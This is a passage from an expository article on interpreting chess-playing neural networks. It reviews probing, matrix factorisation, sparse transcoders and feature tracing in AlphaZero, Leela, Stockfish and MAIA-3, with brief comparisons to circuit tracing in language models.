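| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The value in the first row is zero by definition, because the engine then plays the policy network's first choice. When the engine searches a few thousand positions, forgetting hardly affects its move, but without search, as in the thought experiment, nothing corrects the mistake.

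### Predicting the wrong move

Someone who studied the mate in two using only the look-ahead results would find information about the mating move in the activations, see it reach the square of the queen's capture and confirm that it made the capture more likely. They would then predict the capture, but the network would retreat the queen. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that "circuit discovery alone is insufficient for predicting model behavior". A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out a procedure inside a network. The look-ahead account correctly described part of the network, but the prediction failed because another influence on the same output was stronger.

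The researchers chose the forgotten puzzles because the network fails on them, so this kind of prediction isn't always so inaccurate. Across the forgotten and solved puzzles combined, someone who knew the solutions but nothing about the network would be right about 73 per cent of the time by always predicting the winning move.

The same work can be read more hopefully. Because the researchers knew about Leela's look-ahead, they had reason to find its failures puzzling, and they used the logit lens to choose which layers to examine. They then found a second influence and a change that recovers most of the lost solutions, without having to understand all of the network's weights. If researchers can keep finding such influences, each one might narrow the gap between the known mechanism and the network's actual moves.

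To be predictive, though, the fuller account would have to identify in advance the puzzles where the network finds the right move but plays another. It isn't enough to say that this happens when the winning move looks risky, because the filters also favour sacrifices among the solved puzzles. The strength of the safety preference in a particular position might be a better predictor, but the researchers measured that preference as an average over ordinary positions. They also started with puzzles already sorted by outcome and explained the failures afterwards.

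Even the reading at layer 13 is of limited help. Suppose we know the solution to a puzzle from the combined set. If it leads at that layer, the published figures imply a 17 per cent chance that the network will forget it. If it does not, the chance is about 47 per cent, close to a coin toss. A rule that also used the exact probabilities and the value estimate could probably do better. But by then we would have run 14 of the network's 15 layers, and running the last one would give us the move.

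## Which of AlphaZero's features match human concepts

Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish terms such as king safety only as stand-ins for whatever Leela's network represents. Researchers at DeepMind and Google Brain, with help from the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, had earlier looked in AlphaZero for features that match such terms. AlphaZero is a good test of the meaning claim because it trained only on its own games, so any human concepts its network represents did not come from imitating people.

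### Turning chess concepts into numbers

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) defines a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number. For example, "has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, and king safety gives a score. The researchers took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation and wrote 116 more themselves, including forks, pins, passed pawns and whether a player can capture the enemy queen. They often counted White's version of a concept, Black's version and the difference between them separately, so the list is less varied than its length suggests.

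AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, each with 256 activations for every square, or 16,384 in all. The probe for a concept is a weighted sum of one layer's activations:

estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The z's are the activations, and the researchers fitted the weights w and the constant b. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the sum into a probability. The fitting penalised large weights, which pushed most weights to zero, so the probe relied on few activations. A more powerful probe might have computed the concept itself instead of detecting it in the network's activations.

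The researchers trained a separate probe for every concept at every layer, in snapshots of the network taken during a million steps of training. Each probe learned from up to 100,000 positions from human games and was tested on 30,000 others. For numerical concepts, the score was the share of variance the probe explained. For yes-or-no concepts, they doubled the probe's accuracy and subtracted 1, so guessing scores 0 and 90 per cent accuracy scores 0.8.

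A layer cannot add information about the board, which already determines the value of every concept on the list, but it can put that information into a form from which a concept can be calculated with a simple sum. Decrypting a picture similarly makes it visible without adding anything to it. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on the network's raw input. If a concept is easier to predict from a layer than from the input, the network has partly computed it. They also attached random numbers to the positions and tried to predict those, to make sure that a probe with so many activations to choose from could not fit arbitrary values.

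### What the probes could read

A probe could predict Stockfish 8's total score for a position surprisingly well from AlphaZero's activations. Applied after ten layers, it explained very little of the score's variance early in training, but more than 75 per cent from 64,000 training steps onward. Many other concepts became predictable at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results.

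Probes also did well on specific threats, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen. One such concept was whether the opponent could give mate immediately if it were their turn. Probes detected this more and more accurately all the way through the network, and McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead. Their conclusion fits the later experiments on Leela, but the evidence for it is weaker because they did not change any activations.

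Stockfish's general score for threats was harder to read from AlphaZero's network. The score combines which threats exist with how much each one matters. AlphaZero may weigh threats differently from Stockfish, and a probe cannot separate that from a disagreement about which threats exist. The score was also most readable in an early layer of the trained network and much less readable in later ones. Later layers may use the information and then discard it, or they may keep it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

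The probes did worst on pawns. The number of a player's pawns on the same colour as their bishop was hard to read at every layer, and scores for a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. A low score is weak evidence that a concept is absent, because it may partly reflect the probe's restriction to a few activations. For example, if the network marks the enemy queen's square whenever the queen can be captured, a restricted probe will rely on the squares where queens are usually captured and miss the others. This restriction may affect pawn concepts more because a player has more pawns than any other type of piece.

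Some of the probes' errors pointed to a real difference between AlphaZero and Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In 12 of them, the probe's score for White was much higher than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Many of these positions came halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture that is about to happen because its search follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

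### Patterns without names

A probe can detect only concepts that someone has thought to look for, so McGrath and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes many lists of numbers as mixtures of a few shared patterns, called factors. For example, one square's 256 activations might be roughly 2 times the first factor plus 0.5 times the second. The amounts can't be negative, so factors never cancel each other out. They extracted 36 factors from each layer, 720 in total, and looked at where on the board each factor was strong.

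Some factors were easy to recognise. One in the first layer marks squares that the player's pieces can reach by moving up to three squares diagonally, in one direction only. Longer moves appear in later layers because each calculation in this network combines only neighbouring squares. A factor in the third layer seems to count how many enemy pieces can move to each square, which would help in working out exchanges. Another appears to mark good moves, including the capture of an undefended queen.

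Most factors in the later layers remain unexplained. The researchers suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, that activations in later layers may no longer concern the square they are stored with, or that a factor may be too complex to understand without first understanding the earlier ones. Even the recognisable factors have only provisional labels. The researchers assigned these by looking at 50 random positions, and they say that an interpretation is definitive only after a quantitative test. (The sparse features that Lin and colleagues extracted from Leela are a later attempt to find patterns without naming them first.)

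### Information that the network may not use

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge the usual limit of probes, that information can be present without influencing the move. They add that a probe may detect something other than the concept it is named after. A probe for mate threats might instead detect that several enemy pieces are near the king, which often accompanies a mate threat. Testing the probe on new positions doesn't rule this out, because the two properties occur together there too.

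Networks with similar concepts can still prefer different moves. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights and compared the networks' replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two networks gave the pawn move a6 a probability of more than 85 per cent, while the other two gave it less than 5 per cent and gave the knight move Nf6 about 90 per cent. Both replies are sound, and no one could tell from the reported probe results which one a given network prefers.

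Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, studied Stockfish 14.1, which contained both the old hand-written evaluation formula and the NNUE network. They probed the network for the formula's 13 terms and separately estimated how important each term was to the network's output. These results allow a comparison between what a probe can detect and what matters to the evaluation.

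They measured importance with the Shapley value, which divides the credit for a prediction among the factors that contributed to it. Suppose material alone accounts for 50 per cent of the variance in the output, mobility alone for 30 per cent, and the two together for 60 per cent. Material adds 50 points if we include it first and 30 if second, so its share is the average, 40. Mobility adds 30 or 10, so its share is 20.

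For Stockfish's network, material had the largest share, 41.2 points. The second largest, 18.7, belonged to a term called "winnable", which lowers the score in endings that are hard to win, such as queen against rook. Space, the number of safe squares in the centre, had only 0.2. (The shares add up to about 75 points, although according to the paper a weighted sum of these terms explains less than half of the variance.) Of "winnable" and space, the network made the more important term easier to read. A probe for "winnable" was more than four times as accurate after the network's first layer as on the raw input, while the probe for space hardly improved.

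However, this does not hold reliably. In his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) compared probe results with importance more systematically and found only a moderate correlation. Ranking concepts by how readable they are would therefore often give the wrong answer about which ones matter. The Shapley values measure how well a concept helps to predict the output, but the researchers did not remove the concept from the network to see what would change.

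King safety shows how a concept can matter without matching the human definition. It had a share of 8.6 points in the hand-written formula but only 1.9 in the network. Pálsson and Björnsson examined positions in which the formula and the network favoured opposite sides. They found that the formula often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, and that the network evaluated such attacks more realistically. The network seems to assess king safety differently from the formula, and a probe for the formula's version would largely miss this, so the low share may understate how much king safety matters.

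### Early layers, late layers and shuffled pieces

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that human concepts are easiest to detect in the early layers of a chess-playing transformer built by Ruoss and colleagues. The transformer has 18 layers and 270 million parameters, and it receives the position as a line of text together with a possible move. Its rating is about 2750 without search, but it plays closer to an amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order.

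The study tested for six strategic themes, such as knight outposts (squares deep in enemy territory where a knight is hard to dislodge). The ordinary chess positions came from the Strategic Test Suite, which contains 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by theme. Expert players labelled 240 new Chess960 positions, 40 for each theme. The study then measured how well three kinds of probe could distinguish positions with a theme from positions without it. Guessing would be right half the time.

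In layers 2 and 5, the best kind of probe was usually right 80 to 85 per cent of the time. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent, little better than guessing. This drop doesn't show that the late layers contain unfamiliar ideas, although the researchers call them "alien". At that stage the network only has to finish scoring one move, and it may no longer need to track knight outposts. In AlphaZero, mate threats became easier to detect in later layers, so not all human concepts fade with depth.

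Accuracy also fell when the researchers trained the probes on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960. These are the figures for the best kind of probe:

| Theme | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
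| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

The paper's summary gives the drop in accuracy as 10 to 20 per cent, but its full results table shows drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three kinds of probe. Accuracy in the table stays well above 50 per cent, so much of what the probes learned from ordinary chess carried over.

Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts. The network's poor results in Chess960 suggest that it relies heavily on familiar positions. The probe results are harder to interpret, because the probes were also trained on ordinary chess. A probe for knight outposts might rely partly on a typical pawn formation that is rare in Chess960, even if the network represents outposts equally well in both games.

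The researchers trained new probes on Chess960 alone, a test that could separate the two explanations. Accuracy was again lower than in ordinary chess. But these probes were trained on at most 240 positions, and having so few examples could also explain the lower accuracy. A larger Chess960 collection would help settle the question.

### Looking for concepts that people do not have

All these studies start from concepts that chess players already use. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, also published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that players lack and to teach them to grandmasters.

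They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, because the stronger version had presumably learned something there that the weaker one had not. For each position they ran AlphaZero's search and took the line of play it chose, along with several worse lines that it had considered. They assumed that AlphaZero preferred the first line because of some concept, and that this concept corresponds to a direction v in the activations. They then looked for the v with the smallest total size, ignoring signs, that satisfies

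v · z(chosen line, move t) ≥ v · z(worse line, move t), for every move t

Here z is the list of activations after a given move, and the dot works as in the probe for Leela's third move. Suppose a network has three activations, and after the first move they are (1, 3, 0) on the chosen line and (1, 1, 0) on a worse line. After the second move, they are (2, 4, 1) and (2, 2, 3). The direction (0, 1, 0) gives 3 on the chosen line and 1 on the worse line after the first move, then 4 and 2 after the second, so it satisfies the condition. A list of zeros would also satisfy the condition as written, so the calculation needs some margin between the two sides. If a plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

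The researchers first tried the method on known concepts. For the themes in the Strategic Test Suite, the inequality held in 92 per cent of new cases in the last layer before the network splits into its policy and value parts. Lomasov and colleagues used a different test, but this result is a reason to doubt that strong chess networks generally lose human themes in their late layers.

When they also steered the network along the direction for a theme, its policy network solved more puzzles on that theme. Steering helped more with directions that had passed more of the earlier tests. This is better evidence than a probe can provide, because it shows that the policy network's choice of move can depend on these directions.

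### Teachable and new

The method produces many directions, and some may fit only the position they came from. To find those that apply more widely, Schut and colleagues tested whether another network could learn from them. For each concept, the student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of the positions that best illustrated the concept. This requirement removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts. The researchers trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the concept's positions, then tested it on the rest. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped students much less.

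The researchers used a second filter to test whether each concept was novel. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from top human games through the network. In the layer they used most, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

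"New" here means only that the responses of AlphaZero's network to human games reproduce the concept less well. An idea could pass this filter even if a grandmaster knows it, since it may seldom arise in play or the grandmaster may have rejected it as too risky.

### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated lines but no verbal description of the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

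The paper reports the scores without saying which player earned which. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per test for three players and 16 for the fourth, which gives these counts:

| Player | Before | After | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

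Every player improved, but the fourth player solved only one more puzzle. Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If all the puzzles were equally hard and independent, chance would produce a change this large only a few times in a hundred. But the second set may have been easier, and the researchers acknowledge that difficulty varied.

Practice is a more serious problem. After the first round, the players knew that the expected answer was AlphaZero's move and had seen a dozen or more examples of its play. They could have improved by looking for quieter or stranger moves in general, without learning any particular concept. The researchers trained some of the student networks on random positions as a control, but no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles for comparison. The scores therefore show that top players can learn something from AlphaZero's lines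 in a short time, but not that they learned the concept behind each set of puzzles.

The comments on individual puzzles give a better idea of what there was to learn. In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose to develop White's bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, inviting Black to attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn on h6 weakens Black's king. In one later line, this lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the weakness. Provoking a pawn move this way is an old trick, and Schut and colleagues think the possible novelty is combining it with the sacrifice. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

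Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle, but in the last round rejected its pawn advance to a4 because it seemed to let Black keep an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player had not learned this concept. In other cases, players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which suggests that a person can notice an idea without trusting it.

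### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues describe the concept in the bishop puzzle as a plan that improves one's own pieces, restricts the opponent's and exploits tactical weaknesses. That description fits much of good chess, so it is too vague to pick out the right positions. The direction in the activations is precise, but nobody can read it. The researchers note that conveying such knowledge may require new language, and they used puzzles instead.

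Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed in 2025 that people need new words for machine concepts. Chess players already use words like "zugzwang", which replaces a whole sentence of explanation and helps a student who knows it look for the pattern. A word for one of AlphaZero's concepts could do the same if it applied to many positions and people agreed on which ones.

Merely naming one of the unexplained factors in AlphaZero's late layers would not help anyone understand it. People would first have to learn the concept from examples, as the grandmasters tried to do. To test whether they had learned it, researchers could show them new positions, ask which ones contain the concept, and compare their answers with the network's activations. Schut and colleagues tested only whether players found the right move, and a player can find it for a different reason.

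### Named, learnable or neither

Some of AlphaZero's features seem to match human concepts, such as the signals for capturable queens and mate threats. To the extent that they match, the claim that features have no human meaning looks false for them. But the match is often only partial, as with king safety in Stockfish, and a high probe score does not show that the feature affects the move.

People may be able to learn other features that have no name. The grandmasters' results make this plausible but don't establish it for any single concept. A concept that someone can learn from four examples and apply at the board would lie within Michie's human window, even if nobody could define it in a sentence.

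For the remaining features, nobody has shown either. This group includes most of the late-layer factors, and it may include many of the directions that Schut and colleagues discarded, since nobody tried to learn those. Some may be familiar ideas that a different probe would detect, while others may have no short description in any vocabulary. Nobody has measured the size of this group, so the meaning claim may still be true of most of what AlphaZero's network computes.

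## Tracing one Leela decision feature by feature

Most of the patterns that McGrath and colleagues found in AlphaZero's late layers still have no explanation. One reason may be that a network doesn't have a separate unit for each property. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) notes that single units in language models typically respond to several seemingly unrelated things. If a unit in a chess network is active for pinned rooks, passed pawns and kings in the corner, none of those labels alone fully describes it.

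The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has units by spreading each property over several units. Suppose a network has only two units and stores a pinned rook as (1, 0), a passed pawn as (−0.5, 0.87) and a king in the corner as (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit responds to all three. A later layer can still detect the rook by reading the first unit and setting negative results to zero, which gives 1 for the rook and 0 for the other two. To detect the pawn, it adds −0.5 times the first unit to 0.87 times the second and again sets negative results to zero. If two of the properties occur at once, the result for each is only about 0.5, so the arrangement suits properties that rarely occur together. A list of 1,024 activations can hold many thousands of directions that barely interfere with one another.

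### Splitting the layers into sparse features

Lin and colleagues tried to undo this mixing throughout a Leela network called BT4. It has 15 layers, like the network Jenner and colleagues studied, but is wider, with 1,024 activations for each square. Without search, it solves 99.6 per cent of mate-in-one puzzles, 97.0 per cent of mates in two and 70.7 per cent of mates in five. It also won all five of its games against a player rated above 2100.

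For the ordinary units in each layer, the researchers trained a transcoder, a substitute that takes the same input and tries to produce the same output from a few active features:

z = TopK(Ex + e)

y ≈ Dz + d

Here x is the list of 1,024 numbers that enters the units for one square, and y is the list that comes out. The learned table E and constants e turn x into 16,384 candidate activations, one for each feature. TopK keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has a fixed list of 1,024 numbers in the table D. The transcoder multiplies each active feature's list by its activation, sums the results and adds the constants d. For example, if the candidates were 4, 0.5, 3 and −1 and TopK kept only two, the output would be 4 times the first feature's list plus 3 times the third's, plus d.

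The transcoder can use only a few features at a time, so training favours features that each capture something specific. However, training does not reward features for matching chess concepts.

Attention has a similar problem, because one attention head may do several jobs and several heads may share one job. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) proposed replacing the heads with thousands of much simpler ones, only a few of which are active at a time. Each simple head has its own table of how much every square takes from every other square, but it passes only a single number between squares. Lin and colleagues treat each of these heads as a feature. A feature's activation on h7, for instance, is a sum of contributions from all 64 squares, so a researcher can see that most of it comes from a bishop on d3.

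BT4's replacement has 16,384 features of each type per layer, or 491,520 in all. The researchers trained it on squares from ordinary Lichess games and believe they are the first to break down both the attention and the ordinary units of a whole transformer in this way. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) had studied an older type of Leela network using sparse autoencoders, which split the activations at one point into features without modelling what a layer does with them. Poupart hand-picked the features to illustrate, such as one for rook threats, and found others so tied to particular lines of play that they worked like look-up tables.

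### Checking the labels

Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored BT4's features and single units from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations looked. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and single units 2.05. The attention features might have scored higher if the players had seen which squares contributed to each activation. The scores support the idea that the replacement undoes some of the mixing. But a player can see that a set of boards has something in common without being able to say exactly what.

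For 21 features, Lin and colleagues also wrote a label and a rule that a computer could check. Precision is the share of a feature's activations for which the rule holds. Recall is the share of the squares satisfying the rule on which the feature is active. These are some of the results, with the labels in plain words:

| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight stands here | 100% | 100% |
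| The network's top move lands here | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Own queen or rook can give mate here | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| An enemy rook covers this square along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| The enemy queen threatens mate here | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| This square has the same colour as the own king's | 100% | 8.6% |
| The network's top move starts here | 88.0% | 1.7% |

The feature in the last row has a recall of 1.7 per cent and a precision of 88.0 per cent. In 1,000 positions, the network's top moves start from 1,000 squares, one per position. The feature is active on 17 of these and on about two other squares. The label would be right for only one in 64 squares chosen at random, so it clearly captures something about the feature. But it applies equally well to the other 983 starting squares, where the feature is inactive.

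A detector that responds only to kingfishers would have perfect precision but very low recall for the label "bird". Someone who knew only that label would know that the detector responds to birds, but not that it responds only to kingfishers. These features also have low recall, so their labels leave us in the same position. Even perfect precision may mean little if the rule is easy to satisfy. Half the squares on the board are the same colour as the king's square, so a feature active at random would have 50 per cent precision on that rule. The actual feature has 100 per cent precision, but on average it is active on fewer than three of those 32 squares, and we can't tell which ones from the label.

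The researchers attribute low recall to feature splitting, in which several narrow features each cover part of what a person would regard as one concept. This is plausible, and they could confirm it for a given feature by finding a narrower rule with both high precision and high recall. They attribute some of the lower precision figures to weak activations, which their test counts as errors if they exceed a tenth of the feature's maximum.

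The rules can also be looser than the labels. One feature is labelled as a mating square for the queen or rook, but its rule tests only whether one of those pieces can give check there. The feature's 64.5 per cent precision therefore applies to check, and the published test doesn't measure how often that check would be mate.

### An almost unselected sample

The 21 features are ones that Lin and colleagues had found interpretable, out of nearly half a million, so they don't show what share of all the features has a meaning that people would recognise. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this share in *Chessformer*. They trained a transcoder with 8,192 features on MAIA-3, a network that predicts the moves of human players, and annotated the first 20 features from each of the two layers the transcoder covered. They call this an approximately unbiased sample because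 the order of the features is arbitrary.

Their captions describe 38 of these features, marking six as not interpretable and one as not fully interpretable. The other 31, about four in five, have labels. Many labels are quite specific, such as an enemy knight that the player's bishop attacks and an enemy bishop defends, or a square where a pawn could advance to attack an enemy bishop.

This figure is encouraging but probably too high for Leela as a whole. The two layers came from the middle of the network, and the researchers chose them partly because early checks had found the most interpretable features there. A network trained to imitate people may also represent more human concepts than one trained by self-play. Monroe and colleagues labeled each feature after looking at the positions where it was most active, and did not test the labels' precision or recall.

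Some of the labels suggest how such tests would turn out. One feature responds to either a rook in the corner or a possible move by a centre pawn, so the transcoder does not seem to have separated the two. Two features in the same layer have nearly the same label, a square that both sides' pawns control. If they respond to different things, the labels do not capture the difference.

The transcoder for MAIA-3 reproduces the original output closely, with an error of 1.6 per cent, but it may use many features at once to do so. Its reported sparsity is 0.90. If this means that 90 per cent of the features are inactive, about 800 are still active on each square, compared with 30 in each of BT4's transcoders. A more accurate replacement may therefore be harder to read.

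Half a million features are too many to label by hand. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that all earlier tracing relied on people's ad hoc interpretations of features. They built a system for language models that automatically groups features, describes each group and scores the descriptions. In chess, Lin and colleagues found that language models struggled to label features reliably, even when given the board and the active squares.

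### The checkmate that came second

In the position that Lin and colleagues examine most closely, White can checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8 per cent. It gives 35.8 per cent to a pawn capture on g7, which is also check, and 26.1 per cent to a queen capture on d7. Without search, BT4 would therefore play the pawn capture and miss the mate, an error it makes in only about one in 250 of the mate-in-one puzzles.

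To find out which features influence a move, the researchers steered them one at a time:

new h = h + α × a × w

Here h is the network's list for a square, a is the feature's activation there and w is the fixed list that the feature adds. Setting α to −1 removes the feature's contribution, and setting it to −2 reverses it. The researchers kept the 200 features whose removal changed the move's probability most. They then removed each of these in turn and linked it to any later feature whose activation changed by more than a tenth. They call the diagram a reasoning pathway.

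The mate works only because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, are active on h7 and take information from d3. When the researchers blocked this information in all three, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8 to 23.4 per cent, a drop of 0.28 in log-odds. When they instead subtracted the features at double strength, the probability fell to 0.7 per cent, a drop of about 4 in log-odds.

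They attribute the difference to features in other layers that carry much the same information. This is plausible because the three features write to the network in very similar directions. But subtracting a feature at double strength may also create activations that no real board would produce, so the fall of about five percentage points is the safer estimate of what these three features contribute through the link from d3.

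Black's rook on f7 would defend h7 if Black's knight on g7 were not in the way. The feature for squares that an enemy rook covers along its rank is active on g7 but not on h7. The researchers copied its activation from g7 to h7, as though the rook could reach past the knight. The probability of the mating move fell to 9.3 per cent, a drop of about 1.4 in log-odds. Several later features linked to a queen attack on h7 switched off completely. This is the most convincing test, because it changes a single fact about the position and has the effect a chess player would expect. Copying an unrelated feature of the same strength would be a useful comparison, since any disturbance on h7 might lower the move's probability.

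These two results help explain why the mating move gets as much as 28.8 per cent. They cannot explain why it comes second, because the information about both the bishop and the rook favours it. For that, Lin and colleagues turned to White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate but protects the queen on h3. They tried taking the pawn off the board and, separately, leaving it there but removing the first-layer feature that marks it:

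| Move | Original | Pawn removed | Pawn feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

According to the researchers, the network gives too much weight to the pawn's defensive role. While the pawn is there, the network treats the queen as protected and White's king as fairly safe, so it favors a cautious move. The researchers call this "defensive fixation". It resembles the tendency toward safe play that Sandmann and colleagues found in another Leela network.

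The table shows that the pawn matters, but not why. Removing a first-layer feature that means "own pawn here" is almost the same as taking the pawn off the board, so the close match between the last two columns mainly confirms that the feature is labeled correctly.

Tests of the explanation itself had much smaller effects. When the researchers removed the pawn feature, a feature for queen exchanges on h3 became 37 per cent weaker. This feature tends to be stronger when the queen is protected, so they took the change to mean that the queen now counted as unprotected and needed to move. But subtracting the queen-exchange feature directly, at double strength, raised the probability of the mating move by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 points for removing the pawn feature. It also raised the probability of the queen capture on d7 by 2 points, whereas removing the pawn feature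 nearly eliminated that move. If removing the pawn feature had simply made the network favour moving its queen, both queen moves should have become more likely.

A second test concerned a feature for checks that an enemy rook or queen might soon give. Removing the pawn feature switched this check feature off on g2 and on at g7. The researchers copied its original activation to g7 on the unchanged board, and the pawn capture fell from 35.8 to 32.6 per cent. This fall was in the predicted direction but much smaller than the fall to 1.2 per cent in the table. The two effects might be larger in combination, but most of the pawn's influence and most of the network's mistake remain unexplained.

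### What the pathway leaves out

The replacement layers do not reproduce BT4 exactly. Their errors are on average less than 30 per cent as large as the original outputs, and each layer explains more than 60 per cent of the variance. The attention features do worst in the middle layers, where Jenner and colleagues found information about future moves to be important in Leela's other network.

Lin and colleagues made their interventions in the original network, so the changes in probability are real effects on BT4's choice. The errors do limit the pathway, which can't include anything the features fail to reproduce. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in language models by adding error nodes, which represent the difference between the replacement and the original. Nobody can interpret an error node, but it marks where the explanation is incomplete.

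Making the diagram readable removes much more. In each of BT4's 15 layers, 30 features of each of two types are active on each of the board's 64 squares, which makes 57,600 activations for a single board. If we count a feature separately on each square, the 200 that the researchers kept are about one in 300.

Most of the others may hardly matter, and the researchers chose the 200 by measured effect. But they measured each feature's effect separately. As their own result with the bishop shows, removing one of several features that carry the same information changes little, so a set of such features could be important together and still be left out of the 200. One could check by removing everything except the 200 and seeing whether the network gives roughly the same probabilities. For comparison, Ameisen and colleagues report that their pruned graphs typically have a tenth as many nodes and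 explain 20 per cent less of the behaviour. Even these graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.

The paper traces five positions. One of the other four contains the knight sacrifice on g6 that Jenner and colleagues used. Its pathway includes features for a rook attack on h4 and a feature in the last layer that carries this information back to g6, much as the earlier experiments suggested. In another position, BT4 finds a knight sacrifice on e5 that a player rated above 2100 might miss. Its pathway includes an open file for the rook and a future queen check, but no feature explicitly represents how the knights work together on c3. The network may not have used that idea, or the method may have missed it.

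For a larger set of positions, the researchers compared the pathways of the network's two most probable moves, using the 100 most influential features for each. The two lists shared about 13 features on average, but only about three when the network strongly preferred one move and about 24 when both moves started from the same square. Features also affected other features on their own pathway much more than features on the other move's pathway. These results are the evidence for what Lin and colleagues call parallel reasoning, and they suggest that the network works out its candidate moves largely separately. But some separation follows from the way the network scores moves, and these results, like Cruz's, don't show that the network compares the lines.

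### How often tracing works in language models

Five positions are too few to estimate how often such a pathway would satisfy someone trying to understand a move. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has given a rough estimate for its own work. Lindsey and colleagues traced answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku using a replacement model with 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model appeared to go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, it answered Sacramento.

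Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they note that this share is hard to quantify. They also say that the published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. Their replacement model took the attention patterns as given, so it could not explain why the original model moved information from one word to another. BT4's attention features are meant to fill that gap.

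A stricter test is to run the replacement on its own, without correcting its errors. Ameisen and colleagues did this for a small language model, leaving out prompts that the model got wrong or answered with high confidence. The replacement's most probable next word matched the model's in about half of the cases. The same test on BT4 would measure how often its replacement plays the same move as the network.

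*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scores a graph by how much of the influence on an answer passes only through features, not error nodes. Its new design scored 0.04 higher than a comparable older one across 100 prompts. This makes the graphs more complete, but even a complete graph may be too large to understand.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, collected 926 wrong answers that small language models gave on standard tests of mathematics, programming, following instructions and acting as an assistant. They used a different method to trace why a model preferred a wrong word to a better one. A clean case needed a single word where the answer went wrong and a replacement that corrected it, and only about 21 per cent of the failures met these and their other conditions. The method was informative for only some of these cases. They could have relaxed the conditions,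 so the 21 per cent is not a limit on what tracing can explain. Chess avoids much of the difficulty of finding clean cases, because a wrong move is a single output and a stronger engine can usually supply a better one.

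## Why the mechanism does not give the next move

Tracing explains a move after the network has chosen it. Predicting the move from the same knowledge is harder, and there are three separate arguments that people cannot do it: the arithmetic is too long, no shorter method exists, and a person would have to play as well as the network.

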